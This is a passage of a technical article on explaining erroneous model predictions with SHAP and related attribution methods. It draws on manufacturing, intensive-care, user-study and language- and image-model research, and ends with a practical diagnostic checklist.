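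Replacing the probability with the log loss would make the scores depend on whether the wafer was defective. They would be 0.09, 0.79 and 0.22 for the defective wafer, and −0.12, −0.51 and −0.06 if it had been good. Etch depth still ranks first for the defective wafer, but the ranking now means that it misled the model more than the other readings did. This is useful for improving the classifier, but it does not identify what damaged the wafer.

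The formula can miss a fault in two other cases. A measurement that was not taken on a wafer scores zero, because the method uses the same filled-in value before and after adding it. With 94% of the values missing, the faulty step could easily be one that was not measured. A fault that affects every wafer in a lot equally can also score zero, because the values filled in from the other wafers already contain it.

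The method is better suited to early warning, when nobody knows the outcome yet and the prediction is therefore the right thing to explain. Miyaguchi and colleagues plot how the predicted probability changes as a wafer moves through the factory, and they suggest that engineers could have stopped work on some defective wafers months earlier.

*Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion method from the same team. The method trains a model to predict defect density from any initial part of a wafer's route, then scores each step as the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. Subtracting the observed density from both predictions doesn't change the score, so this method is deviation-insensitive too. The paper cites Idé and Abe's finding that Shapley values are "deviation agnostic" but explains the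 term as ignoring how far an input lies from a normal process state, whereas Idé and Abe meant the distance between the prediction and the target. Readers who take the term in the paper's sense could easily miss that the new method is also deviation agnostic in Idé and Abe's sense.

*Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025) replaces the prediction after each step with the best outcome still achievable. The model is trained on observed defect densities, but the scores for a new wafer depend only on its route. On data from 787 wafers, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the true densities (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.61 for a linear baseline. Marked jumps in the scores coincided with unusually long waits at certain tools, a suspected cause of the defect. Explaining a prediction can therefore lead to the cause of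 a defect when the prediction is right and the model has learned the real cause, but a failed prediction gives reason to doubt both conditions.

### Patients whom several models misjudged

If the scores for wrong predictions had a recognisable pattern, an analyst could use them to spot errors even without a target in the value function. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, looked for such a pattern in the records of 58,266 patients from American intensive care units. They trained logistic regression and two tree-based models, XGBoost and AdaBoost, to predict which patients would die in hospital. They repeated the training 100 times, each time using a random 75% of the patients and testing on the rest. They also included the predictions of APACHE IV, an established score for the severity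 of illness. They counted a patient's prediction as consistent if more than 90% of all the predictions for that patient agreed.

| Prediction and outcome | Patients | Share | Ventilated |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicted to live, lived | 34,056 | 58.4% | 12% |
| predicted to live, died | 546 | 0.9% | 17% |
| predicted to die, lived | 6,572 | 11.3% | 61% |
| predicted to die, died | 3,984 | 6.8% | 69% |
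| no consistent prediction | 13,108 | 22.5% | 36% |

The paper's abstract gives 6,527 for the third group, which is inconsistent with the 11.3%. The last column is the share of patients who were on a ventilator when their breathing rate was at its worst.

The typical ranges of SHAP importance overlapped across the groups for every plotted feature. The misclassified patients resembled those with the same prediction rather than those with the same outcome. Patients wrongly predicted to die were nearly as likely to be on a ventilator as those who died, and five times as likely as correctly predicted survivors.

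This is expected, because a model gives similar predictions to similar patients, and the SHAP scores for two patients with the same prediction have the same total. The plot for a false alarm will therefore tend to look like the plot for a correct one. But Stenwig and colleagues compared one feature at a time, so they could have missed a combination of features that distinguishes the groups. A score that combines several measurements of severity did separate the groups more clearly.

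Two likely reasons for the errors would not appear in any SHAP plot. One is the cut-off for predicting death, which Stenwig and colleagues set to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a model with accurate probabilities, that rule puts the cut-off at the overall death rate, here about 10%. A patient with a 15% risk is then predicted to die, although they are much more likely to survive. Only 38% of the patients consistently predicted to die did so, but the survival of many of the others may have been unsurprising and not a failure of the model. The other reason is that the models used data only from the first 24 hours in intensive care, which become less relevant as the stay goes on, and the misclassified patients stayed in hospital longer.

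### Do SHAP scores help people notice errors?

A person who knows the field might still sense from a SHAP plot that a prediction is wrong. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) tested whether such plots improve decisions. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, usually with the four largest Shapley scores and a short text based on them, then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence. The experiment compared eight versions of Shapley values with a control that had no explanation.

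None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those in the control condition, and chance could account for all of these differences. Three versions clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of higher confidence by 1.49 to 1.58. When the model's score was further from the truth, participants did much worse, but their confidence fell far less than it should have. A one-unit increase in the study's measure of the model's error multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.19, but the odds of higher confidence by only 0.80.

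These results do not rule out a modest benefit, since the odds ratio for the version with the best accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. The drop in accuracy on cases that the model got wrong does not prove that participants simply followed the model, because those cases were probably also harder for people. The study did not report separately whether explanations helped on those cases, but if they had helped much, overall accuracy should have risen.

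*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a more direct test, although the judges were apparently language models. The researchers copied 60 energy forecasts and falsified past consumption in the copies, lowering it in cold weeks and raising it in warm ones, then recalculated the predictions and SHAP values. Judges who saw the features, the SHAP values and some performance measures accepted 95% of the genuine cases as reliable but flagged only 30% of the falsified ones. When they also received a written explanation of the SHAP values, they flagged 15%.

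The SHAP values in this experiment were correct, because they divided up the predictions the model made from the false inputs. The values add up whether the inputs are true or false, so nothing in the plot looks wrong. A fluent description of the values apparently makes the case look even sounder. The experiment had no condition without SHAP values, so it cannot show whether they helped or hurt.

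Even correct attributions are hard to interpret. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a study in which 200 people used explanations in the style of feature attributions to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Even when the explanations were fully correct, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well misidentified the pattern the AI had used.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a design better suited to the question. Its model predicts bike rentals but was trained on too little data, so it makes systematic errors and an attentive person can outperform it. In a pilot, all 42 participants saw plots of how the features contributed to the prediction. The groups differed only in whether they could discuss the model in conversation or had a fixed set of questions and answers, so the pilot does not test whether the plots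 themselves help people find errors.

### Tracing the errors of image and language models

Some recent research on image and language models explains a quantity that includes the correct answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why a language model chose a wrong token (a word or part of a word) over the right one. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score called a logit. Tan and colleagues subtract the right token's logit from the wrong token's and trace the difference back to the input words, using layer-wise relevance propagation instead of Shapley values. The right answer does not cancel out, because it determines which logit they subtract.

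Researchers collected 926 failures of two small open models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path. They found a suitable pair in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the test, or about 200 in total.

In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in a larger model. Attributions to input words explained most of the failures outside mathematics, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced them through the model's layers. People judged these explanations by eye, knowing the right answer, which makes it easy to read a pattern into them. Stronger evidence comes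 from an experiment in which hiding the highest-scoring input tokens, about two on average, was enough to turn the model away from the error.

With images, too, an analyst has to decide whether to explain the model's wrong label or the true one. *PhaseWin* (2026), which presents a fast search for influential image regions, treats finding the regions that support each label as a separate task.

An error may also come from the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced a model's misclassification of a single image back to its training images. They estimated whether a little more training on each training image would raise or lower the loss on the misclassified image by comparing the two images' gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. They then located the parts of the training image that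 mattered most.

When the model labelled a sheep as a dog, one of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian that resembled the sheep, and the other showed a dog with a sheep, where the influence came from the dog. In another experiment, Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep. The model learned to use the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. A standard heat map of such a test image highlighted the sheep, since the image had no square. The most influential training images did contain the square, and the method highlighted it. This is good evidence because the researchers had planted the fault and so knew what caused the errors.

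The target affects this method's scores through the loss, but how much it matters depends on the task. Bacha and George compare only the directions of the gradients. For a model that predicts a single number with squared error, the gradient of the loss is 2(f(x) − y) times the gradient of the prediction, so changing the target could only reverse the signs of all the scores. With many classes, the direction of the loss gradient depends on which class is true.

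*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) extends the idea to models that answer questions about images. It compares one correct answer with one wrong answer. For the wrong answer, the influential training examples centred on a conspicuous but misleading part of the scene. These two examples illustrate the method but are too few to establish how often it works.

### From the record to the right question

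The analyst should first check the record, because explaining a wrong target or input is wasted effort. This means finding the original source of the target, confirming the units and times, and comparing doubtful readings with a second instrument if possible. The analyst should also find out which values were measured and which were filled in by software. In the intensive-care data, 73% of patients had no recorded oxygen concentration, and Stenwig and colleagues filled in the average. A filled-in average usually gets a SHAP score near zero, which doesn't mean that oxygen was unimportant for the patient.

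The next step is to compare the deviation with the model's usual errors, preferably on similar cases. The forecast for the house in Ontario was off by 3.15, about 21 times the average error, so it deserves an investigation. Case B is less clear, because an error that chance produces once in 16,000 cases is rare for a model used once a day but expected about daily from one that makes 16,000 predictions a day. If the deviation is ordinary, the best explanation may be that the model is only that accurate, and the diagnosis can stop.

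If the deviation is unusual, the analyst should write down the question before choosing a method. Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to people using methods for questions they were not designed to answer, often because nobody had stated the choices behind the scores. The table lists the main questions and the methods that fit them.

| Question | Value function or method | Data needed | What the result cannot show |
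|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model predict this value? | Prediction (the usual SHAP scores) | Model, background cases | Why the prediction missed the target |
| Did each feature move the prediction towards the target? | Squared error or log loss | The same, plus the target | Errors from features that did not affect the prediction |
| Which feature values make this outcome surprising? | Log-likelihood of the target | A probability model of features and target | Whether the reading, the label or chance is at fault |
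| What change to the input would make the model predict this outcome? | Likelihood compensation or generative perturbation analysis | Model, target, noise level, feature scales | Whether the input was really wrong |
| Where in the system did the disturbance begin? | Outlier score, with noise terms as players | Causal graph, equations, past cases | Whether a mechanism failed or a sensor misread it |
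| Why did the model prefer this wrong answer to the right one? | Difference between two outputs | Right answer, access to the model's internals | Why the model learned that preference |
| Which training examples contributed to the error? | Similarity of loss gradients | Training data, target, access to the model's internals | Whether this case's own input or label is wrong |

The third column is often the deciding factor. An engineer who wants to know where a disturbance began but has no causal graph cannot use SHAP scores as a substitute. It is better to report that the question cannot be answered from the available data, or to answer a narrower question and say so.

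### Change the target and see whether the scores move

Before interpreting the scores, the analyst can test whether they depend on the error by recomputing them with different targets while keeping everything else fixed, including the model, the input, the background cases, the random seed and any penalties. Three targets are usually enough: the observed one, one equal to the prediction, and one as far from the prediction as the observed target but on the other side. For case B these are 4, 0 and −4.

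| What the scores explain | y = 4 | y = 0 (no error) | y = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, or prediction minus target | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Expected squared error | (−4, −1) | (−4, −1) | (−4, −1) |
| Log-likelihood of the target | (−3.86, −1.91) | (0.68, 0.22) | (−3.86, −1.91) |
| Prediction, with the target known | (−2.27, −1.07) | (0, 0) | (2.27, 1.07) |
| Correction from likelihood compensation | (1.33, 0.67) | (0, 0) | (−1.33, −0.67) |

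The first two rows fail the test, so their scores cannot explain why the model missed by 4.

For a classifier, an analyst could test whether a method explains the error by swapping the label and checking whether the scores change. This takes a minute and doesn't require knowing the theorem. Trajectory Shapley Attribution fails the test because it gives a wafer the same scores whether the label is "defective" or "good".

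The test is worth repeating for each failed prediction, because its result can depend on the case as well as the method. For example, the scores for the squared error of the expected prediction change with the target in case A but not in case B. It also helps to check whether the proportions of the scores change. In case A they do not, so the target adds no information about which feature matters more.

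Passing the test does not make an explanation right. A method that simply divided the deviation equally among all the features would pass.

### Compare the case with similar ones that went well

Finally, the analyst should check how well the model predicted past cases with similar inputs. If it was usually right, the model probably works for such inputs, and the error more likely comes from the record, noise or a variable that the model lacks. If it missed most of them in the same direction, the model is the likely source. If there are no similar cases, the model was extrapolating, and its error is less surprising.

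A few neighbours can be enough. In case B, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the average outcome of 25 cases close to (0, 0) has a standard error of 0.2, small enough to tell a true average of 0 from one of 4.

The comparison with past cases depends on how similarity is measured. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), about 100 non-experts judged whether a model's classifications were correct. One group saw the nearest past cases by the usual measure of distance, and the other saw cases similar in the features that mattered most for the classification. The second group gave the model's wrong classifications a lower average rating for correctness (2.49 against 2.83), while ratings of its correct classifications were almost the same in both groups (4.33 and 4.35). The improvement was small, but it came from better detection of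 errors rather than general distrust.

Feature scores can help an analyst choose which cases to compare, even when they cannot explain the deviation. For the house in Ontario, the analyst would find past hours with similar weather and recent consumption, check how far off the forecasts for those hours were, and ask what happened in the house during the hour when consumption reached 4.75.
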